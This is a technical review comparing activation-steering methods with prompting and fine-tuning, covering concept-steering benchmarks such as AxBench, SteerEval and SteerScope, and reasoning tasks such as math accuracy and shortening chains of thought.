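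The model must answer an everyday instruction while bringing in a concept that is usually unrelated to it. For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote one instruction per concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, and ranges from 0 to 2.

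A second test measured how well each method detects the concept in a text. Some texts lacked the concept but used a related word in another sense. The table gives averages over the four layers and reports detection as AUC, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often a method outscored the matching SAE feature, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method | Steering | Detection | Win rate against SAE |
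|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 43.0% |

(The win rates come from the paper's table. Its text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for the mean difference.)

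Prompting scored highest, and its lead was larger on the 9B model than on the 2B model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, scored 0.633. On the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other.

For SAE features, as for probes, better detection did not lead to better steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

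Whether fine-tuning beat steering depends on which of the two LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) counts as. LoReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small change to the hidden states of some prompt tokens. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues, in a later benchmark, count it as steering. By Yang and colleagues' definition, a steering method had already beaten the fine-tuning method LoRA in 2025.

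Even prompting averaged less than half of the maximum score on AxBench, partly because the model must both answer the question and bring in an unrelated concept, and these goals conflict. Few users want an answer about holiday planning that also mentions syntax errors. A low score is therefore weak evidence about steering a model towards something more natural, such as a friendlier tone.

The scores also depend on an LLM judge. In a check on 9B outputs that Yang and colleagues describe, five people each rated 30 steered responses. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people agreed only moderately about what counts as expressing a concept. GPT-4o-mini both judged the outputs and wrote the training responses, which may have favoured the methods that learned to reproduce its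 writing.

### Did AxBench treat sparse autoencoders fairly?

The SAE features did badly even though every concept was the label of one of them. That is an advantage only if the labels are accurate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

Researchers have defended SAEs in two ways. Arad and colleagues blamed the choice of feature, since filtering features by output score made steering much more effective in their tests. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the labels are the problem and replaced them with human-written ones.

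Their labels are the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 forums and measured the share of each post's tokens on which each feature was active. If a feature is active on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and few in other posts, "baseball" becomes its label. They ignored tags with too few posts, dropped features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

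They then ran the AxBench test at layers 17 and 32. With labels from several of the forums, steering scored close to AxBench's LoRA result. A hundred random features with their original automatic labels scored about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had found, so an unrelated difference in the set-up doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement also held at layer 17, which they had not used to develop the method.

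This result only partly restores the case for steering with SAEs. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than most automatic labels, and it stayed ahead of steering. Jørgensen and Hansen write that their method is not fully competitive with prompting, although the paper's subtitle states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Their LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts rather than their own, and LoRA was one of the weaker baselines on the 9B model. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag, so their results show how well SAEs steer towards concepts they represent clearly. An operator who needs one particular concept may find no feature that represents it well.

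It is unclear which part of the method matters most. The output score gave only a modest improvement, in contrast to Arad and colleagues' results. With their original labels, the features the method selected also steered better than random ones, so better features account for some of the gain and better labels for the rest. The researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the method.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found clear mistakes by the judge. In one case, a feature labelled "Spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. When steered strongly towards China, the model recommended the Forbidden City in answer to a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

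### Trained vectors catch up

Designers of steering methods have used AxBench as a target, and several have since reported matching or beating prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte collected the published scores at layer 20 and added their own. In the table, "text" means that training made sample responses more likely, and "states" means that training made the hidden states match those of a prompted model.

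| Method | Layers steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | – | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Mean difference | One | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | One | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | One | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Constant vector, text | One | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Constant vector, states | One | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| S-PSR, text | One | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| S-PSR, states | One | 0.367 | 0.900 |
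| HyperSteer | One | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant vectors, states | All | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| A-PSR, states | All | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS, which trains a vector on preferences between responses, closed much but not all of the gap with prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that it also narrowed the gap on Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. They report that trained interventions had a clear advantage over prompts when the aim was to keep a concept out of the text, because jailbreak prompts could make a model ignore a written instruction, while the interventions remained effective.

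HyperSteer, which generates a vector from a description, matched prompting only for concepts in its training data. Sun and colleagues also tested it on 500 unseen concepts, where it scored 0.608 on the 2B model and 0.934 on the 9B model, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The unseen concepts are the more important test, because the main reason to use a generator is to avoid collecting examples for every new concept, and prompting doesn't need examples either.

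A-PSR, which imitates a prompt at every layer, scored higher than the prompt on both models. The improvement came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. A-PSR sets a separate strength for every token, but copying the hidden states of a prompted model and steering at every layer both seem to have mattered more. Constant vectors at every layer, trained on the same target, scored 0.783 and 1.053, and at a single layer of the 9B model, a constant vector did as well as S-PSR.

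Training choices also affect scores. AxBench included a constant vector trained to make sample responses more likely, which scored 0.001 and 0.024 at layer 20 of the two models. Heyman and Vandeputte trained essentially the same kind of vector and got 0.504 and 0.633. A method's poor result on this benchmark may just reflect poor training choices.

The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because researchers choose the steering strength from 14 options for each concept but try only one prompt. Writing 14 prompts per concept and keeping the best would probably raise prompting's score too.

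A-PSR did well outside AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They adjusted the steering strength until the text was as coherent as a prompted model's, then had a judge rate the trait from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
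| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| S-PSR, states | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| A-PSR, states | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The lead over prompting is about one point on the two Llama models but 12 points on Qwen, perhaps because Qwen was less likely to follow instructions to behave badly.

An operator can also combine steering with prompting. Adding S-PSR, trained on text, to a prompt raised four models' compliance with IFEval format instructions from 62–86% to 83–93%, but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. For someone who already has access to a model's internals, adding steering to a prompt may be better than replacing the prompt with steering.

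### Broad traits and exact words

AxBench mixes broad concepts with narrow ones. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, separated them in a benchmark called SteerEval. It covers personality, sentiment and features of language such as redundancy, and each target belongs to one of three levels:

- **Level 1** sets what to express, such as personal autonomy.
- **Level 2** sets how to express it, such as by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice.
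- **Level 3** requires particular wording, such as the term "self-authored".

There are eight concepts at each level in each area, or 72 in total. Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini rated concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is again the harmonic mean of the ratings. The table averages the published scores over the three areas and three models.

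| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Principal component | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Mean difference | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

At the broadest level, the mean difference and RePS did about as well as a plain prompt. Both fell behind at level 2, mostly because prompting improved. At level 3, the mean difference was barely better than no steering, and RePS lost more than half its score.

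The mean difference scored the same at levels 1 and 2 and collapsed only when the target was an exact word, although Xu and colleagues describe control as degrading as targets become finer. Increasing the steering strength often damaged the text without producing the word. Exact words are probably harder for steering than for prompting because a prompt can contain the word for the model to copy, while a vector has to single it out from the whole vocabulary. A vector also affects every token, although the word needs to appear only once.

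The mean difference nearly matched prompting on broad traits here, but scored about a quarter as much as prompting on AxBench. The difference in concepts is a more plausible explanation for this than SteerEval's cleaner training pairs. SteerEval's questions stay within the same subject area as the target, so a model can express autonomy while answering them, whereas an AxBench response often has to change the subject. The two answers in each SteerEval training pair also differ by as few words as possible, which could help. But when Yang and colleagues computed the mean difference from paired answers to the same questions for AxBench concepts, its results hardly improved.

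SteerEval has only eight concepts in each cell and covers only single-turn questions. Xu and colleagues searched over steering strengths but don't claim to have found the best settings for every concept. They also left out A-PSR and HyperSteer, the methods with the best AxBench scores, so the collapse at level 3 may not occur with every form of steering.

### More effect, more side effects

SteerScope, published by Yang and colleagues in October 2026, is the widest comparison so far, with 23 methods. It uses AxBench's concepts and the same two Gemma-2 models. Its 15 metrics include concept strength and eleven side effects, such as lost relevance, lost fluency, social bias and over-refusal.

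To compare methods, the researchers rescaled each of the eleven side effects to a fraction of its possible range and averaged them. Whenever a steering method, at any strength they tried, put more of the concept into the text than their main prompt did, it also caused more side effects.

A method could fail the test by adding much more of the concept than prompting did while doing slightly worse on other measures. A-PSR did roughly that, so the result doesn't mean that prompting was better in every respect. The table shows changes from the unsteered model for 50 concepts with English instructions. The simple prompt is a fixed one-sentence instruction to include the concept even if the result makes no sense.

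| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Main prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2B | Simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 2B | Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 9B | Main prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
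| 9B | Simple prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| 9B | Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

On the 2B model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but it lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. A-PSR still scores higher by the harmonic mean. It used a single strength for all concepts, so tuning for each concept can't explain its lead. An operator might choose A-PSR if the concept matters most, but would choose the prompt if the question also needs to be answered.

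The prompt's wording mattered a lot. On the 9B model, the simple prompt produced slightly more of the concept than A-PSR but reduced relevance far more. Steering therefore gave a better trade-off than the simple prompt, but not a clearly better one than the careful prompt. Yang and colleagues tried only these two prompts, and a careful but more insistent one would be worth testing.

Evidence since AxBench has moved in favour of steering over fine-tuning. On the 9B model, A-PSR put far more of the concept into the text than LoRA did, with about the same side effects on relevance and fluency. On the 2B model, it put in more of the concept than LoRA but reduced relevance more.

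The main result depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no other method produced more of the concept than the main prompt while causing fewer side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about one or two side effects may therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

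Both models are small and more than two years old. Larger models follow written instructions better, but steering can also improve with size, as A-PSR and the prompt both did from the 2B model to the 9B one. These results can't show which method would work better on a current model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Training data and other languages

A prompt needs no training examples, while the best steering methods need many. Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples per concept from 6 to 144. The mean difference and HyperSteer kept much of their effect with a few examples, while A-PSR, ReFT-r1 and LoRA needed more. HyperSteer has an advantage because its network learns from many concepts at once.

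In a separate test, each method was trained on five different sets of 24 examples per concept. The table shows the average gain in the harmonic mean.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| RePS | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Mean difference | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With this little data, A-PSR fell behind the prompt on both models. The researchers kept the strengths they had chosen with the full training data, so strengths chosen for the smaller sets might have recovered some of the lost performance.

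The main prompt also kept nearly all of its gain when the user's instructions were in other languages (100% on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B model). A-PSR kept about as much (92% and 96%), while HyperSteer and RePS each kept only 57% and 76%.

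## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning on reasoning tasks?

Steering has shown no clear advantage over prompting or fine-tuning on reasoning tasks so far. A short request to be concise usually shortens a model's reasoning at least as well as a simple steering vector does. Vectors calculated from hidden states raise accuracy by a few points at most, which is often too little to distinguish from chance. Few studies compare steering with fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and fine-tuning did about as well or better in most of their tests. Much of the evidence comes from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT.

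### RealControlBench

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compared steering with prompting on five tasks: solving mathematics problems, shortening reasoning, following instructions, using tools, and judging whether an agent's next action is safe. It tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT.

They calculated four kinds of vector for the residual stream (mean difference, principal component, LAT and linear probe) and tested inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads. On Gemma, they also tested SAE features. They compared these methods with the unsteered model and with a prompt that stated the target behaviour, but not with fine-tuning.

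For the accuracy test, they divided the 500 problems of MATH-500 into 160 for building vectors, 60 for choosing settings such as the layer and strength, and 280 for the final test. They then used the same settings on two competitions, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems).

Each vector came from pairs of solutions to the same problem. The positive example was a correct solution from GPT-5.1, and the negative was the tested model's own solution, whether or not it was correct. Qwen3-8B solves about four in five of these problems unaided, so most of its pairs probably contrast two correct solutions. Its vector may therefore reflect GPT-5.1's style as well as whatever makes GPT-5.1's solutions correct.

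The table converts the published percentages into problems solved on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, in that order.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 228 / 24 / 3 | 136 / 10 / 2 | 141 / 5 / 0 |
| Prompt | 222 / 23 / 6 | 146 / 9 / 2 | 134 / 3 / 0 |
| Mean difference | 235 / 24 / 3 | 129 / 12 / 3 | 141 / 5 / 0 |
| Principal component | 235 / 24 / 7 | 137 / 11 / 3 | 143 / 5 / 0 |
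| LAT | 232 / 24 / 8 | 139 / 14 / 1 | 139 / 6 / 0 |
| Linear probe | 236 / 24 / 5 | 145 / 11 / 1 | 143 / 5 / 0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 233 / 23 / 7 | 133 / 12 / 1 | 142 / 6 / 0 |
| SAE feature | – | – | 139 / 5 / 0 |

With the best steering vectors, the three models solved 8, 9 and 2 more of the 280 MATH-500 problems than they did unsteered, a gain of 0.71 to 3.22 percentage points. Steering beat the prompt on Qwen and Gemma, where the prompt slightly lowered accuracy, and came within one problem of it on Llama.

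These gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Steering usually fixes some problems and breaks others. Suppose the probe vector fixed 19 of Qwen's MATH-500 problems and broke 11, for a net gain of 8. If steering had no real effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. All five methods helped Qwen on MATH-500, which is better evidence of a small gain than any one result, but they used the same example pairs, so the results are not independent. On Llama, two of the five methods lowered the score.

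LAT raised Qwen's AIME accuracy from 10.00% to 26.67%, but this is only a change from 3 problems to 8. Even if Qwen still solved the original three, five changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in 16, and LAT was the best of five methods, which makes a chance gain more likely. LAT also did not help Qwen on AMC. With LAT, Llama solved four more AMC problems but one fewer AIME problem, so a gain on one test did not predict a gain on the other.

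### Shorter reasoning in RealControlBench

For the length test, GPT-5.1 wrote a detailed solution to each of 64 MATH training problems, listed its essential steps, and then wrote a concise version using the same method. The concise version had to keep at least 80% of those steps, and the detailed one had to be two to five times as long. Cai and colleagues then ran each tested model on both versions and averaged its hidden states over the reasoning to get the positive and negative examples.

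They tested the vectors on all 500 MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 3,072 tokens. The table shows the change in reasoning length, followed by accuracy.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – / 80.6% | – / 50.6% | – / 48.4% |
| Prompt | −41.5% / 77.0% | −29.6% / 47.2% | −38.4% / 43.8% |
| Mean difference | −3.2% / 81.8% | −19.3% / 30.6% | −1.0% / 48.4% |
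| Principal component | −2.0% / 80.6% | −3.0% / 49.0% | −1.7% / 49.4% |
| LAT | −2.7% / 80.6% | −20.0% / 30.6% | −1.4% / 49.2% |
| Linear probe | −1.6% / 81.2% | −22.8% / 33.8% | −2.3% / 48.4% |
| Inference-time intervention | +1.5% / 80.0% | +2.1% / 51.8% | −2.1% / 46.0% |
| SAE feature | – | – | −1.0% / 48.6% |

The prompt shortened reasoning far more than any vector, but lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.6 points. The vectors barely changed the length on Qwen and Gemma. On Llama, three of them shortened reasoning by about a fifth, but accuracy fell by 17 to 20 points.

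The table has only one setting for each method, so it doesn't show whether another strength would have given a useful saving with a smaller downside. Cai and colleagues don't describe a separate set of problems for choosing the strength in this test.

### Why papers on length steering report larger savings

Papers introducing length-steering methods often report token savings of a fifth or more with little loss of accuracy. *VERS* is closely comparable to RealControlBench because both test Qwen3-8B. In *VERS*, an ordinary mean-difference vector saved 26.7% of tokens on 400 MATH problems, compared with 3.2% in RealControlBench. The VERS vector saved 31.9% and changed accuracy by 0.1 points.

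The results probably differ mainly because Vitenko steered the model in its thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought, while Cai and colleagues switched this mode off for the length test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT are not reasoning models, so their solutions contain less of the repeated checking that length vectors usually suppress.

The vectors also came from different text. Vitenko used the model's own reasoning, taking the mean difference between activations just before it wrote "Wait" and those just before ordinary steps. Cai and colleagues averaged over complete solutions by GPT-5.1. Ye and colleagues found that averages over finished answers make poor steering vectors. Vitenko also tuned the steering strength separately for each model on 400 development questions.

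RealControlBench therefore shows that a standard recipe for steering doesn't reliably shorten ordinary step-by-step answers. It is weak evidence about models that overthink.

### Tool use and instruction following

Prompting also did better on most of the other tasks. In the instruction-following test, the model had to write in lowercase, answer in one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, or end with "Hope this helps!" Prompting succeeded in 90–96% of cases, while the best vectors averaged 28–39%. No vector got any model to end with "Hope this helps!", which is consistent with the poor results for exact words in SteerEval. Cai and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best settings for each vector, which should have favoured steering.

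In the tool-use test, the model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that no suitable tool was available. With steering, Qwen made the right first decision in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% with a prompt. But when the user supplied the missing information, the steered model completed the task less often. In longer conversations, the best steering vectors beat the prompt on all three models, but only by 6, 14 and 1 conversations out of 600.

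Cai and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the right vector could match a prompt. As in attribution patching, a small change δ to the hidden state raises a target score by about s·δ, where s is the score's gradient. For a change of length B, the largest possible gain is

largest gain ≈ B‖s‖

and the vector that achieves it points along s. If s is (0.3, 0.4) and B is 2, the largest gain is 1.0, whereas a prompt that moves the state by (2, 0) gains only 0.6. (The full argument also requires that the change leave other abilities alone.)

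However, this argument covers the prompt's effect on only one hidden state. A prompt also changes the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the model attends to as it generates text. The best direction can also vary between contexts, but the benchmark used fixed vectors. The argument therefore applies only to an ideal vector in one context, and the usual methods may not find such a vector.

### A prompt and a vector on the same reasoning model

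Wang and colleagues lengthened and shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a vector from a single example problem, but their main results don't compare steering with prompting. In *VERS*, Vitenko made that comparison on Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, adding "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." to the system prompt.

On the full GSM8K test, steering saved 45.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, while the prompt saved 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. Of the 1,319 questions, 322 were harder for the model, which solved 63.3% of them without steering or the prompt. On these harder questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while steering left it about the same.

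On MATH-500, steering with the VERS vector saved 31.3% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. The prompt gave a similar trade-off to an ordinary mean-difference vector. The prompt saved 23.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while the mean-difference vector saved 20.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points. Random vectors of the same strength as the VERS vector made the reasoning 5–8% longer.

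At half strength, the VERS vector saved 29.8% of tokens on 400 other MATH problems and lost 1.62 points. This looks better than the prompt's result on MATH-500, but Vitenko did not test the prompt on the same 400 problems. How many tokens a prompt saves also depends on its wording. In a development test, the prompt Vitenko used saved 30.3% of tokens, while a second prompt saved only 5.9%.

Steering lowered accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, the VERS vector did not lower accuracy on level 1 problems but lowered it by 8.2 points on level 5. On 128 competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.0 points in four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and the larger models did not reliably avoid the loss.

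### Penalising hesitation and stopping early

Developers can also shorten reasoning without prompting, steering or training, either by making words such as "wait" less likely or by stopping the reasoning once the model seems to have an answer. Vitenko compared both methods with steering on the same 400 MATH problems, using Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 91.4% of them unaided.

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
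|---|---|---|
| VERS vector, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| VERS vector, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| SEAL vector, tuned | 18.6% | −1.8 |
| Ban on hesitation words at the start of paragraphs | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| Ban on hesitation words everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| Early stopping | 37.6% | −2.9 |

The early-stopping method, DEER, prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait" and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DEER saved more tokens than the VERS vector at full strength, with a similar loss of accuracy. Steering at half strength lost less accuracy than DEER but also saved fewer tokens. DEER's token count includes the trial answers but doesn't measure the delay they cause.

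Banning words doesn't necessarily stop a model from checking its answer. In one example, the model could no longer write "But", so it continued checking in Chinese.

A softer penalty worked better in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026). Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and it can make a reasoning model hesitate much more. When one method reduced the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 3 bits, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 52% of its errors, it found the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 26% at full precision.

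The researchers chose 50 tokens, such as "Wait", "But" and "maybe", and subtracted a fixed penalty λ from their scores at every step:

new score = old score − λ

If "Wait" has a score of 5, "So" has a score of 4 and no other token is likely, the model writes "Wait" 73% of the time. With λ = 2, that falls to 27%. The model can still write "Wait" when its score is high enough, which a ban would prevent.

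Lotfi and colleagues tested the penalty on five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It shortened reasoning by an average of 12–23%, and accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Penalising random tokens had almost no effect, and penalising mathematical and formatting tokens made the reasoning up to 41% longer. The penalty may do less for models at full precision, which have less unnecessary hesitation to remove. The penalty is closely related to steering at the last layer.

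Early stopping could in principle save many more thinking tokens than current methods do. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming, cutting each chain of thought at many points and having the model answer 16 times from each. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below that peak.

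This peak probably makes the potential look larger than it is, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 32 stopping points. If accuracy is measured from 16 answers at each point, the highest measurement will typically be about 75%. A real stopping method also has to choose when to stop without knowing the right answer. The publicly available methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of the ideal results.

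Vitenko found that reasoning after an answer appears can still be useful. On 387 questions, mostly from GSM8K and difficult for Qwen3-1.7B, the model reasoned until it gave the same trial answer four times in a row. Returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue without steering. Ending the reasoning there and letting the model write a final answer lowered it by 3.9 points. Continuing with steering used 75% fewer tokens from that point on and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, though the true change could be as large as 3 points either way.

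### Comparisons with fine-tuning

Direct comparisons between steering and fine-tuning on reasoning are rare. Sinii and colleagues' reward-trained vectors came close to full fine-tuning, but training such vectors is itself a very small form of fine-tuning. *VERS* includes a comparison with calculated vectors, though it mainly tests whether a model can learn from steered solutions.

Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B in two ways. The first trained it on its shortest correct solutions with steering switched on. The second used preference training on its own unsteered solutions, mostly to make it prefer short correct solutions to long ones. The table shows the results on MATH-500 relative to the original model.

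| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS vector | 31.3% | −3.1 |
| Mean-difference vector | 20.1% | −1.5 |
| Prompt | 23.9% | −1.8 |
| Training on steered solutions, full | 29.2% | −2.8 |
| Training on steered solutions, LoRA | 32.8% | −2.3 |
| Preference training, full | 25.3% | −1.0 |
| Preference training, LoRA | 23.8% | −1.5 |

Preference training with full fine-tuning saved more tokens than the mean-difference vector or the prompt and had the smallest loss of accuracy. On 400 other MATH problems, it saved 23.0% of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. But the differences between the methods are small, each accuracy figure is uncertain by more than a point either way, and Vitenko trained each model only once. Fine-tuning also used a pool of 13,598 training questions, while the mean-difference vector came from 297 solutions.

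The ranking was different on Qwen3-8B. Preference training on unsteered solutions reduced token use by only 8.5% on 1,000 MATH problems. Training on steered solutions reduced it by 33.2% but lowered accuracy by 0.85 points, whereas steering the model that produced those solutions barely lowered its accuracy on the same problems. Steering may therefore be the better choice for Qwen3-8B, at least if the operator can keep the vector switched on.

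*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning on logic. Models tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is plausible. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid but has a true conclusion. The researchers trained small networks to predict what a model's hidden state would be if letters replaced the nouns, then steered the model towards that state, so the steering depends on the input.

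Their score penalises a model for relying on plausibility:

score = accuracy × (1 − gap)

The gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. A model that scores 95% on the first kind and 65% on the second has an average accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.30, so its score is 56%.

The researchers trained the networks only on English and also tested them in nine other languages. The table compares steering, fine-tuning with a LoRA variant, and a chain-of-thought prompt, in that order, for the three models with results in every language group.

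| Model | English | Six widely used languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.4 / 98.6 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 84.6 / 57.7 | 64.8 / 70.1 / 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.0 / 98.8 / 69.9 | 89.0 / 93.4 / 58.5 | 73.5 / 77.0 / 53.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 / 88.1 / 34.3 | 75.4 / 78.2 / 34.2 | 53.0 / 53.7 / 50.0 |

Steering beat the prompt in all nine cases, by as much as 62 points. This is the clearest win for steering over prompting on a reasoning task. However, the steering networks were trained on more than a thousand labelled arguments, while the prompt contained none. Adding worked examples to the prompt would have made the comparison fairer.

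Fine-tuning beat steering in seven of the nine cases. In languages other than English, only three models have results for both methods, and on those models fine-tuning was ahead by about 2 points in the widely used languages and 3 points in the others. The averages that Maraia and colleagues report for these languages slightly favour steering, but they compare six steered models with only three fine-tuned ones. In English, where all six models have results for both methods, steering averaged 97.0 and fine-tuning 95.9, and each method did better on three models.
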